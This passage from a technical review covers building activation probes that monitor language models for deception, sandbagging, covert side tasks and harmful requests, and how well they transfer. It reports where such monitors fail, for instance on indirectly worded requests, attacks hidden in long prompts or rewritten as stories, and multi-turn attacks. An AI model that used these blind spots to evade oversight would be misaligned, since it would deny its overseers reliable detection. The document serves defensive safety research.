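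With only five or six domains, setting some aside leaves few for fitting the monitor and choosing k. The builder can instead use each domain once as the final test, choosing k again on the others each time. Six domains then require 6 × 5 = 30 fits for each candidate k, plus six final fits, which takes little compute for a linear monitor.

Rescaling belongs in step 3 because the mean and spread of future data are unknown when a monitor is deployed. Subtracting the new domain's own mean leaves a linear monitor's AUROC unchanged, but it shifts every score relative to the threshold and can hide many false alarms. Dividing by the new domain's spread also changes the monitor's direction. Computing principal components requires no labels, but including the test domain can still leak information, because some components may then describe variation found mainly in that domain.

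Results vary so much between domains that comparing simple averages can mislead. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, holding out each of 29 datasets in turn. The best average AUROC was 0.918 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, but only about 0.01 across random folds. An average over 29 datasets therefore has a standard error of about 0.05, which would hide most differences between values of k. It is better to calculate the difference in results between two values of k within each domain, then average those differences, because a hard domain tends to be hard for both.

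Removing the directions that identify a dataset does not reliably improve accuracy on held-out datasets. Fomin removed the 16 directions that were most informative about dataset identity, and held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average, though it rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the directions that identify the dataset therefore also help to identify malicious prompts.

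More varied training data has worked better. In Kumar's style tests, it restored transfer without any increase in k. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, mostly conversations with follow-up questions, and tested them on AI agents secretly pursuing a side task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 over 14 scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. That probe had far more capacity than a linear one, so variety may not fully explain its performance. Performance improved as they added training examples from the same families.

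### Which components transfer

Neither large nor small inputs consistently work better on held-out domains. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and varied how many layers the detectors could use. The last hidden layer gave most of the benefit on familiar lie types, and adding earlier layers did not always help on unseen ones. Fomin replaced raw activations with the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few active features out of many. On held-out datasets, this lowered the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.838 for Llama-3.1-8B but raised accuracy from 68.3% to 76.2% for Gemma-3-27B.

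Yoo and Skapars separated the choice of components from their number. They trained only on the role-playing dataset, which had 172 deceptive and 59 honest responses after they dropped the ambiguous ones. They averaged activations over each response at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, rescaled them with the training set's statistics and computed 100 principal components. They tested on sandbagging, insider-trading reports and denials of insider trading in reply to a direct question.

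The 100 components contained enough information to support an accurate monitor for every target. Probes trained on these components with each target's own labels reached AUROCs of 0.936 on the reports, 0.950 on the denials and 0.869 on sandbagging. However, fitting on the role-playing data produced a different direction.

Yoo and Skapars ran their greedy search, which adds one component at a time, on four fifths of the target data and tested on the remaining fifth. They used the target's labels only to choose components, and the search stopped when no addition raised the AUROC by more than 0.001.

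| Input to the probe | Weights learned from | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions | Role-playing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language-model judge | Role-playing | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen greedily | Role-playing | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| All 100 components | The target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On the denials, the search kept about eight components, but the full probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room to compare methods.

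The greedy search's choices explain why taking the same number of components in order of variance did so much worse on the reports and on sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on all the insider-trading reports, it kept 13 components, including numbers 6, 62, 89 and 97. Including all 13 by taking components in order would require k = 97, which adds 84 components that the search did not choose. The ordinary role-playing probe relied on earlier components, with ten of its 15 largest weights on the first 12. A probe restricted to its most heavily weighted components transferred no better than the full one.

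Choosing the components that best separate the target's classes did not work reliably either. On sandbagging, it gave an AUROC below 0.5, even though the components were chosen using sandbagging labels. Each component adds vΔ to the separation on the target, where v is its weight from role-playing and Δ is the difference between the target's class means along that component. If v and Δ have opposite signs, a component with a large Δ reduces the separation, while one that doesn't separate the target's classes leaves it unchanged.

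The language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, needed no target data. For each component, it received the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. Using only these components closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy result on the reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. One of the 19 contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. The greedy search had kept component 9 for both targets, but the judge gave it only 3; it contrasted language about medical leave with language about projects.

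The greedy figures are an upper bound, since the search needs labels from the target. Only five components appeared in more than one of the three greedy selections, so components that work for one new domain may not work for another. The evidence also comes from one model and one small training set. Still, probes with 15 to 19 inputs ranged from poor to nearly as good as a probe trained on the target, so choosing the components deserves at least as much effort as choosing k.

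### Persona components and reversed rankings

The components can also come from different data than the labels. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and computed principal components of these averages, with a default assistant for reference. They built a similar set for sycophancy. They then projected ordinary labelled datasets onto the first three components and fitted logistic regression.

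The persona components improved transfer for most pairs of training and test sets across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, but they lowered some scores when both sets came from the same dataset. A builder who tests only on a random split of one dataset could therefore reject a three-dimensional input that works better on new data. Mahadik and Skapars explored several families of characters, so the advantage still needs to be confirmed on datasets they didn't use in that search.

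Averaging AUROCs across domains requires care when a probe ranks responses in reverse. In the transfer tests on five small models, probes trained on role-playing did this on sandbagging responses. Multiplying their scores by −1 would give AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.843, but a builder would need labelled sandbagging examples to know that the sign was wrong. The lowest AUROC, 0.157, therefore counts as worse than 0.5 when choosing k, even though the probe clearly responds to something in the data.

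That figure came from Llama-3.1-8B, for which Yoo and Skapars measured 0.606 on the same pair of domains. The two tests used activations from different layers and differently filtered responses. Because two versions of the same transfer test gave such different results, a builder should keep the layer, pooling and data fixed while comparing values of k.

### Judging k at the false-alarm rate in use

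The value of k with the highest AUROC may not catch the most cases at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of negative examples are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at both k = 10 and k = 100. The scores of positive examples have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 at k = 10, and mean 3.5 and standard deviation 2 at k = 100.

| | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
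|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.961 | 57% | 28% |
| k = 100 | 0.941 | 72% | 58% |

Real monitors show similar effects. In the 12-model study of harmful intent, two directions with almost equal AUROCs differed by nine percentage points in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) trained a monitor that predicts refusals specifically for false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% rate made detection worse.

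A threshold for a low false-positive rate needs many negative examples. Suppose the builder sets it at the highest score among m independent negatives. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores fall below the level that a share α of all negatives exceeds, which has probability (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the builder needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), Gao gives 59 as the number of negative examples needed to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The same formula gives 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These examples must be separate from those used to fit the monitor and choose k. The strategic-deception training set has 306 honest responses, so setting a 1% threshold this way would use nearly all of them.

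Using only the minimum of 299 negatives also lowers detection. A threshold at the highest of their scores has an average false-positive rate of 1/300, or 0.33%, which is stricter than the 1% the operator asked for. If positives score three standard deviations above negatives on average, a monitor catches 75% of them at a 1% false-positive rate but only 61% at 0.33%. With 473 negatives, the builder can set the threshold at the second-highest score with the same confidence, and larger samples bring the false-positive rate closer to 1%.

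The builder must count false alarms by the unit that triggers a review, such as a single check or a whole task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will have at least one false alarm. If one alarm is enough to trigger a review of the task, the builder should give each task its highest score and compare values of k on those scores.

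A monitor may not be useful even with enough negatives to set its threshold, as Gao found with an agent exposed to prompt injections. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for 5% false positives, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Other monitors with thresholds set for 10% false positives had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. The formula assumes that the negatives used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as those seen in deployment.

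Harmless requests on dangerous topics can violate that assumption badly. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted harm probes for five models on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, with thresholds intended to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. He then tested the probes on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as spreading malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. AUROCs fell from at least 0.996 on the broad data to between 0.701 and 0.860, and the thresholds blocked 69–99% of the harmless requests. Resetting the thresholds on other matched pairs still left an average error rate of 23–33% across the two classes. The negatives used to choose k and the threshold should therefore include the hardest harmless requests the monitor is likely to receive.

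### Refusals and text classifiers as baselines

A larger k can improve detection without adding protection. If the extra components contain the refusal direction, a harm monitor may catch more requests only because it better predicts which ones the model will refuse. It may also respond to wording that a small text classifier could detect without activations.

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 activation monitors on 15 models against both alternatives. They used reworded requests, including harmful ones with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with alarming words. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless requests as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful requests.

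A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class also caught 32% at the last token of the user's instruction. A logistic regression trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples (vectors that a separate, small language model computes from the text) caught 33%. A classifier based on word frequencies caught 24%. The one clear advantage of the activations was that the linear probe ranked persuasively framed requests better than the embedding classifier in all 15 models.

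At the last token before the reply, a monitor based on class means caught 44%, more than the refusals in 12 models and fewer in none. To find out why, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Scores at this token followed each model's own decision, and across the 38 monitors only those that clearly followed it caught substantially more than the refusals. If π is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, the monitor's gain over refusal is

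(1 − π)h_ans − π(1 − h_ref),

where h_ans and h_ref are the shares it catches among answered and refused requests. At the median values this is 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 0.10. The positive term depends on what counts as an answer. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for standard phrases, and in an audit of 135 replies without those phrases, only 13 gave harmful help. Much of the apparent gain thus came from evasive or partial replies.

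*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) instead measured detection separately for requests the model refused and requests it answered. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness and sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma-4-31B. The model answered 12 requests at least once in their bluntest form and 340 in their most indirect form. At its chosen threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table gives results on the indirect requests for two activation probes, followed by two text classifiers.

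| Monitor | AUROC | Caught, refused requests | Caught, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

The attention probe has a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard, a text classifier with 120 billion parameters, but catches fewer than half as many of the requests the model answers. Karne found that the models' internal harm signals and the monitors' scores fall as wording becomes less direct, even when the intent is the same. Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests.

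Neither study varied k, but both provide a way to check a gain from added dimensions. Suppose going from 10 to 100 components raises detection from 40% to 50% at a fixed false-positive rate, and the model refuses half of the harmful requests. If detection rises from 60% to 80% among refused requests and stays at 20% among answered ones, the larger monitor stops no additional harmful answers. If the gain comes from answered requests, the builder should fit a text classifier on the same training domains and compare it at the same false-positive rate. If the text classifier also catches those requests, the extra components may save computation, but they have not detected anything that could not be detected from the text alone.

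## When a nonlinear monitor or several monitors are worth the cost

A monitor with one direction can flag several kinds of deception, but at a strict threshold it catches fewer cases than a separate monitor for each kind. A builder who wants a single alarm can still use several directions, as long as a nonlinear step comes between the inner products and the final score. Computation is rarely an obstacle, since with d = 4,096 the largest monitor described here has about a million weights, compared with eight billion in Llama-3.1-8B. The main drawbacks are false alarms and the need for additional labels.

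### Three designs and their sizes

The simplest design fits m linear probes and keeps the highest score:

s(x) = max(w₁·x + b₁, …, wₘ·x + bₘ).

A builder can also learn a rule for combining the m scores. The rule has to be nonlinear, because a weighted sum would use only one direction. One suitable rule converts each score to a probability πⱼ and returns 1 − (1 − π₁)…(1 − πₘ), which is the probability that at least one kind of deception is present if the kinds are independent.

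A polynomial monitor adds powers of further inner products to a linear score. With degree N and R factors for each power p from 2 to N, the score is

s(x) = b + w·x + Σₚ Σᵢ λₚᵢ (uₚᵢ·x)ᵖ.

At N = 2, the added term is the quadratic xᵀWx, where W has rank at most R. An unrestricted W would have 8.4 million distinct entries.

Attention probes combine the activations x₁, x₂, … of many tokens. Each head h has a vector qₕ that decides which tokens count and a vector vₕ that scores them:

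s = b + Σₕ Σₜ aₕₜ (vₕ·xₜ), where aₕₜ = exp(qₕ·xₜ) / Σᵤ exp(qₕ·xᵤ).

For a text of one token, every aₕₜ is 1, so the score uses a single direction, the sum of the vₕ. The heads therefore add directions only when they weight tokens differently. Kramár and colleagues first pass each token's activation through a neural network with two layers of width 100, which makes the score nonlinear even for one token. With ten heads, this design has about 422,000 weights.

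Multilayer probes join the activations from all layers into one vector and score it linearly at each token. Their nonlinear step is usually taking the maximum score over tokens.

| Monitor | Weights at d = 4,096 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | 4,097 | |
| Maximum of m linear probes | 4,097m | 16,388 for m = 4 |
| Quadratic with R factors | 4,097(1 + R) | 266,305 for R = 64 |
| Degree 5 with R factors per power | 4,097(1 + 4R) | 1,052,929 for R = 64 |
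| Attention with H heads, no neural network | 8,192H + 1 | 81,921 for H = 10 |
| Linear over L layers | 4,096L + 1 | 131,073 for L = 32 |

### What a maximum gains and what it costs

Suppose one probe detects concealment and another detects exaggeration. Suppose also that when the model is honest, their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each kind of deception raises only its own probe's score, by 3 on average. A 1% false-positive rate then requires a threshold of 2.58 on the maximum of the two scores or 3.29 on their sum.

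A concealment that scores 3.2 on the concealment probe and −1 on the other has a maximum of 3.2 and a sum of 2.2, so only the maximum exceeds the threshold. If a response scores 2.4 on both probes, its maximum is too low, but its sum of 4.8 is well above the threshold. Taking the maximum therefore suits kinds of deception that occur separately, while summing suits cases where weak evidence appears on several probes.

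Every added probe is another chance for a false alarm. If each of m independent probes keeps the threshold that gives it a 1% false-positive rate, the combined alarm flags 1 − 0.99ᵐ of honest responses. Raising the thresholds brings the rate back to 1% but loses some detections:

| Kinds of deception, one probe each | False alarms if thresholds stay the same | Caught by the maximum at 1% | Caught by the sum at 1% |
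|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 67% | 42% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 58% | 20% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 42% | 6% |

The detection rate falls much more slowly with the maximum than with the sum, but going from four probes to 16 still lowers it by 16 percentage points. Adding a probe for a kind of deception that hardly ever occurs makes the alarm worse. If two probes give nearly the same scores, combining them adds few false alarms but also catches little that either alone would miss.

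### Probes for particular kinds of deception

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built such probes by changing only the pair of instructions in the strategic-deception probe's method. Sixteen pairs each targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or a white lie, and seven control pairs targeted behaviour such as joking or role-play. This approach requires no new labelled responses for each kind, because the instruction supplies the label.

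Across 2,000 probes for Gemma-2-9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of factual statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens.

Using the best targeted probe for each of ten deception datasets raised the mean AUROC by 0.108, from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.797. The gain was smallest (0.001) on a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false, and largest (0.323) on lies told under pressure about known facts. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose from 0.518 to 0.657.

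These gains are overstated because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using the same responses they scored it on. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. With that error, the best of 16 equally good probes with independent errors would score about 0.13 above its true AUROC. The actual bias is probably smaller, since most datasets are larger and many of the probes' scores are correlated. A builder also can't choose a different probe for each response without knowing what kind of deception to expect.

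Taking the maximum score over the probes would avoid that choice, but the study leaves combinations to future work. Its correlations suggest that 16 probes are more than necessary. The scores for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97. The 16 probes formed four clusters, one of which contained only the counterfeiting probe. Using one probe from each cluster would keep much of the variety and add fewer false alarms than using all 16.

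A probe trained on one kind of lie may not detect related kinds well. Moustafa and colleagues trained logistic probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and tested them on four other datasets. With activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, training on fabrications gave the best probe for the game in which the model misleads a user about itself. Training on omissions gave the best probe for both datasets in which the model lies when faced with a harmful request. For the dataset involving a secret about the user's gender, the best probe was trained without any of these additional lies.

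The mixture was never the best choice. Other researchers did get good results by training one probe on varied deception, but their training data resembled the test data more closely. Mixing three kinds of lie from one source may add little of the variety the new data require. It also leaves fewer examples of each kind if the total stays the same.

### Quadratic and polynomial scores

A quadratic monitor can detect deception along an axis on which honest and deceptive responses have the same mean. On the axis from the earlier example, where honest responses average 0, concealments +2 and exaggerations −2, squaring the score raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.86. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection rises from 19% to 28%, and the monitor now detects concealments and exaggerations equally often.

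The maximum of x and −x would rank responses in the same order as x². But fitting separate probes for concealment and exaggeration requires a label for each act, whereas a quadratic monitor can learn the pattern from the pooled label "deceptive". The quadratic monitor has to use differences in covariance, which take more data to estimate than differences in means.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested polynomial monitors on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts with 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. They set aside a fifth of the training examples for choosing settings. They trained monitors of degree 5, with 64 factors per power, by fitting the linear probe first and then adding one higher-power term at a time, freezing each term before fitting the next. An operator can therefore stop after any term and still have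 a usable monitor.

The table gives F1 scores on the test set. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts flagged, and 100 is perfect. The quadratic probe has no separate linear term.

| Language model | Linear | Quadratic | Degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
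| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 84.5 |

The degree-5 monitor scored 0.0 to 1.4 points higher than the linear probe. Changing the data had a much larger effect. On Gemma-3, the linear probe's score fell from 97.8 on held-out training examples to 88.0 on the test set. Some kinds of harm also showed larger gains than the average. In another layer of Gemma-3, accuracy rose by almost ten points for private information about individuals and for social stereotypes.

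The best evidence that the extra terms help on new data also comes from this layer. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts with a different definition of harm, the degree-5 monitor flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts and caught 82.2% of toxic ones, while the linear probe flagged 12.5% and caught 78.7%. Because false alarms fell while detection rose, a different threshold alone cannot explain the improvement.

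Varying the number of factors R between 32 and 256 made little difference. With R = 1, the monitor often failed to improve reliably on the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend an R of at least about 32. This does not mean that harm has 32 dimensions in the language model, because some factors may duplicate each other and a larger R may also make the monitor easier to fit. Oldfield and colleagues also extended the polynomial to degree 10 and found that performance levelled off at high degrees.

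They did not test small datasets, but they expect polynomial monitors to need stronger regularisation there. Moustafa and colleagues ran such a test for deception, using a quadratic monitor and 1,000 additional training examples. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the quadratic monitor's average AUROC over four datasets and two layers was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. On the game about the model itself, in the later layer, it scored 0.67 and logistic regression scored 0.84. On Gemma-2-27B the quadratic monitor did better, averaging 0.56 against 0.50, but about nine-tenths of that gain came from one dataset. Neither monitor is usable with averages this close to chance, and the extra capacity did not solve the problem of transfer.

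A builder with little data could reduce the activations to 50 principal components before fitting a quadratic monitor. A complete quadratic score on those components has 1,326 weights, fewer than a third of the number in a linear probe on all 4,096 dimensions. Neither study tried this, and it would work only if the differences in covariance lie within the chosen components.

### Attention and long inputs in Gemini

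In tests at Google DeepMind, the rule for combining tokens mattered more than it would on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained monitors to detect cyber-attack requests on 3,175 short examples, then tested them on inputs that included harmful requests hidden in very long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The overall error in the last column covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

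| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, maximum over tokens in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, then the maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

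Averaging fails on long inputs because a short attack hardly changes the mean over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this dilution but, like taking the maximum over many probes, creates more chances for a false alarm. If 900,000 tokens gave independent scores, each would need a false-positive rate of about one in 90 million to keep false alarms at 1% per prompt. The monitor in the last row averages within each window before taking the maximum, which reduces the noise in each score while preserving a local signal.

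Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.4%, but it took 22 times the resources. A builder who knows how future inputs will differ can therefore replace some training data with a suitable monitor design.

The windowed monitor still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. The training set had only 41 examples of the multi-turn attacks. No design was best on all the test sets, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires varied training data as well as a suitable architecture.

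Some of the advantage over linear probes may come from how the linear probes were trained. On public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, linear probes trained with the same software had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached about 0.95. The paper attributes this gap to settings tuned for larger monitors. On these datasets, where training and test data came from the same source, attention probes beat logistic regression 0.94 to 0.93 on truthfulness and 0.94 to 0.83 on everyday moral judgements.

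An operator can also use a cascade, which sends only uncertain cases to a classifier that needs more compute. Passing 8% of inputs from the windowed monitor to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. A polynomial monitor can form a cascade that needs less compute, by using only its linear score for clear cases. On WildGuardMix, this often matched the full polynomial with only slightly more compute than a linear probe.

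### How many labels a flexible monitor needs

Most of these studies used a single training-set size, so they cannot show how much training data makes a flexible monitor worthwhile. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, varied the number of labels from 32 to a million. They built six datasets of paired texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, and trained probes on 20 base models. Their most detailed comparisons use true and false statements and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

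They compared a logistic regression on the last token at one layer with a multilayer probe that scores every token. For the multilayer probe, the error followed

1 − AUROC = F + (0.5 − F) · B/(B + n√M), with F = 0.15 · M^(−0.22),

where n is the number of labels, M is the model's size in billions of parameters and B is about 3,400. F is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For the 7-billion-parameter model (M = 7.6), the formula gives an AUROC of 0.63 with 612 labels, the number of responses in the strategic-deception training set, and 0.86 with 10,000. The formula was typically within about 0.03 of the measured error. B has to be fitted again for each task and model family.

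The point at which a more flexible design took the lead depended on what it added:

| More flexible design | Simpler design | Labels at which it first led |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights over the last 64 tokens | Last token only | 316 (32B), 1,000 (7B), 3,162 (1.5B) |
| Every token and every layer | Last token, one layer | 10,000 (14B and larger), 31,623 (7B and smaller) |
| Neural network on the last token | Linear score on the last token | No gain at 1,000,000 |

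Too flexible a design hurt performance when labels were scarce. With 32 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe's AUROC was 0.28 higher than the multilayer probe's. With a million labels, the multilayer probe's AUROC was higher by 0.08 on the smallest model but by less than 0.005 on the two largest. Learned token weights were more useful with a moderate number of labels, raising AUROC by 0.025 to 0.046 at 10,000.

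Over 13 models, a neural network of width 256 changed the AUROC by −0.001 on average, which is strong evidence against adding nonlinearity at a single token for this task. Wu and Wei also tested low-rank heads, which pass the activation through two linear maps in a row, and found almost no difference from a linear probe. Any difference could only come from fitting, because two linear maps that end in one score still use one direction. Neither result rules out gains on other tasks, such as the modest gains for harmful prompts.

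The accuracy formula for difference-of-means monitors predicts the order of the first two rows but not the number of labels at which the multilayer probe overtakes the last-token probe. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the last-token probe has 5,120 inputs and the multilayer probe has 327,680. The scaling laws predict errors of 0.077 and 0.065, respectively, at a million labels. If we use these errors as the limits and convert the formula from accuracy to AUROC, the multilayer probe should overtake at about 2.2 million labels, but the measured curves crossed at 9,100.

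By counting weights, the formula overestimates how many labels a multilayer probe needs by a factor of more than 200, probably because it treats every input as independent. Activations in neighbouring layers are largely redundant because all layers add to the same residual stream. The formula is more accurate in predicting that a design with more inputs performs worse than one with fewer when labels are scarce, even if it performs better when they are plentiful.

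To choose a probe for a new model, a builder can fit the scaling laws on smaller models of the same family. In 200 random cases across the six datasets, this method chose the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. Using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layers probe above that succeeded in 68% of cases, and always using the all-layers probe succeeded in 61%. Choosing the best single layer also improves a probe, and takes less compute than using all layers. With 100,000 labels, moving the last-token probe from the last layer to one between 64% and 80% of the way through the model reduced its error by 0.018 to 0.085.

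All these crossing points were measured on test examples built the same way as the training data. Under distribution shift, they can move in either direction. In Gemini, combining tokens differently helped with only 3,175 examples because it suited the change in length, whereas a quadratic score trained on 1,000 additional examples gave no consistent gain on new kinds of lies. A builder should therefore compare learning curves on held-out domains, at the false-positive rate the alarm will use.
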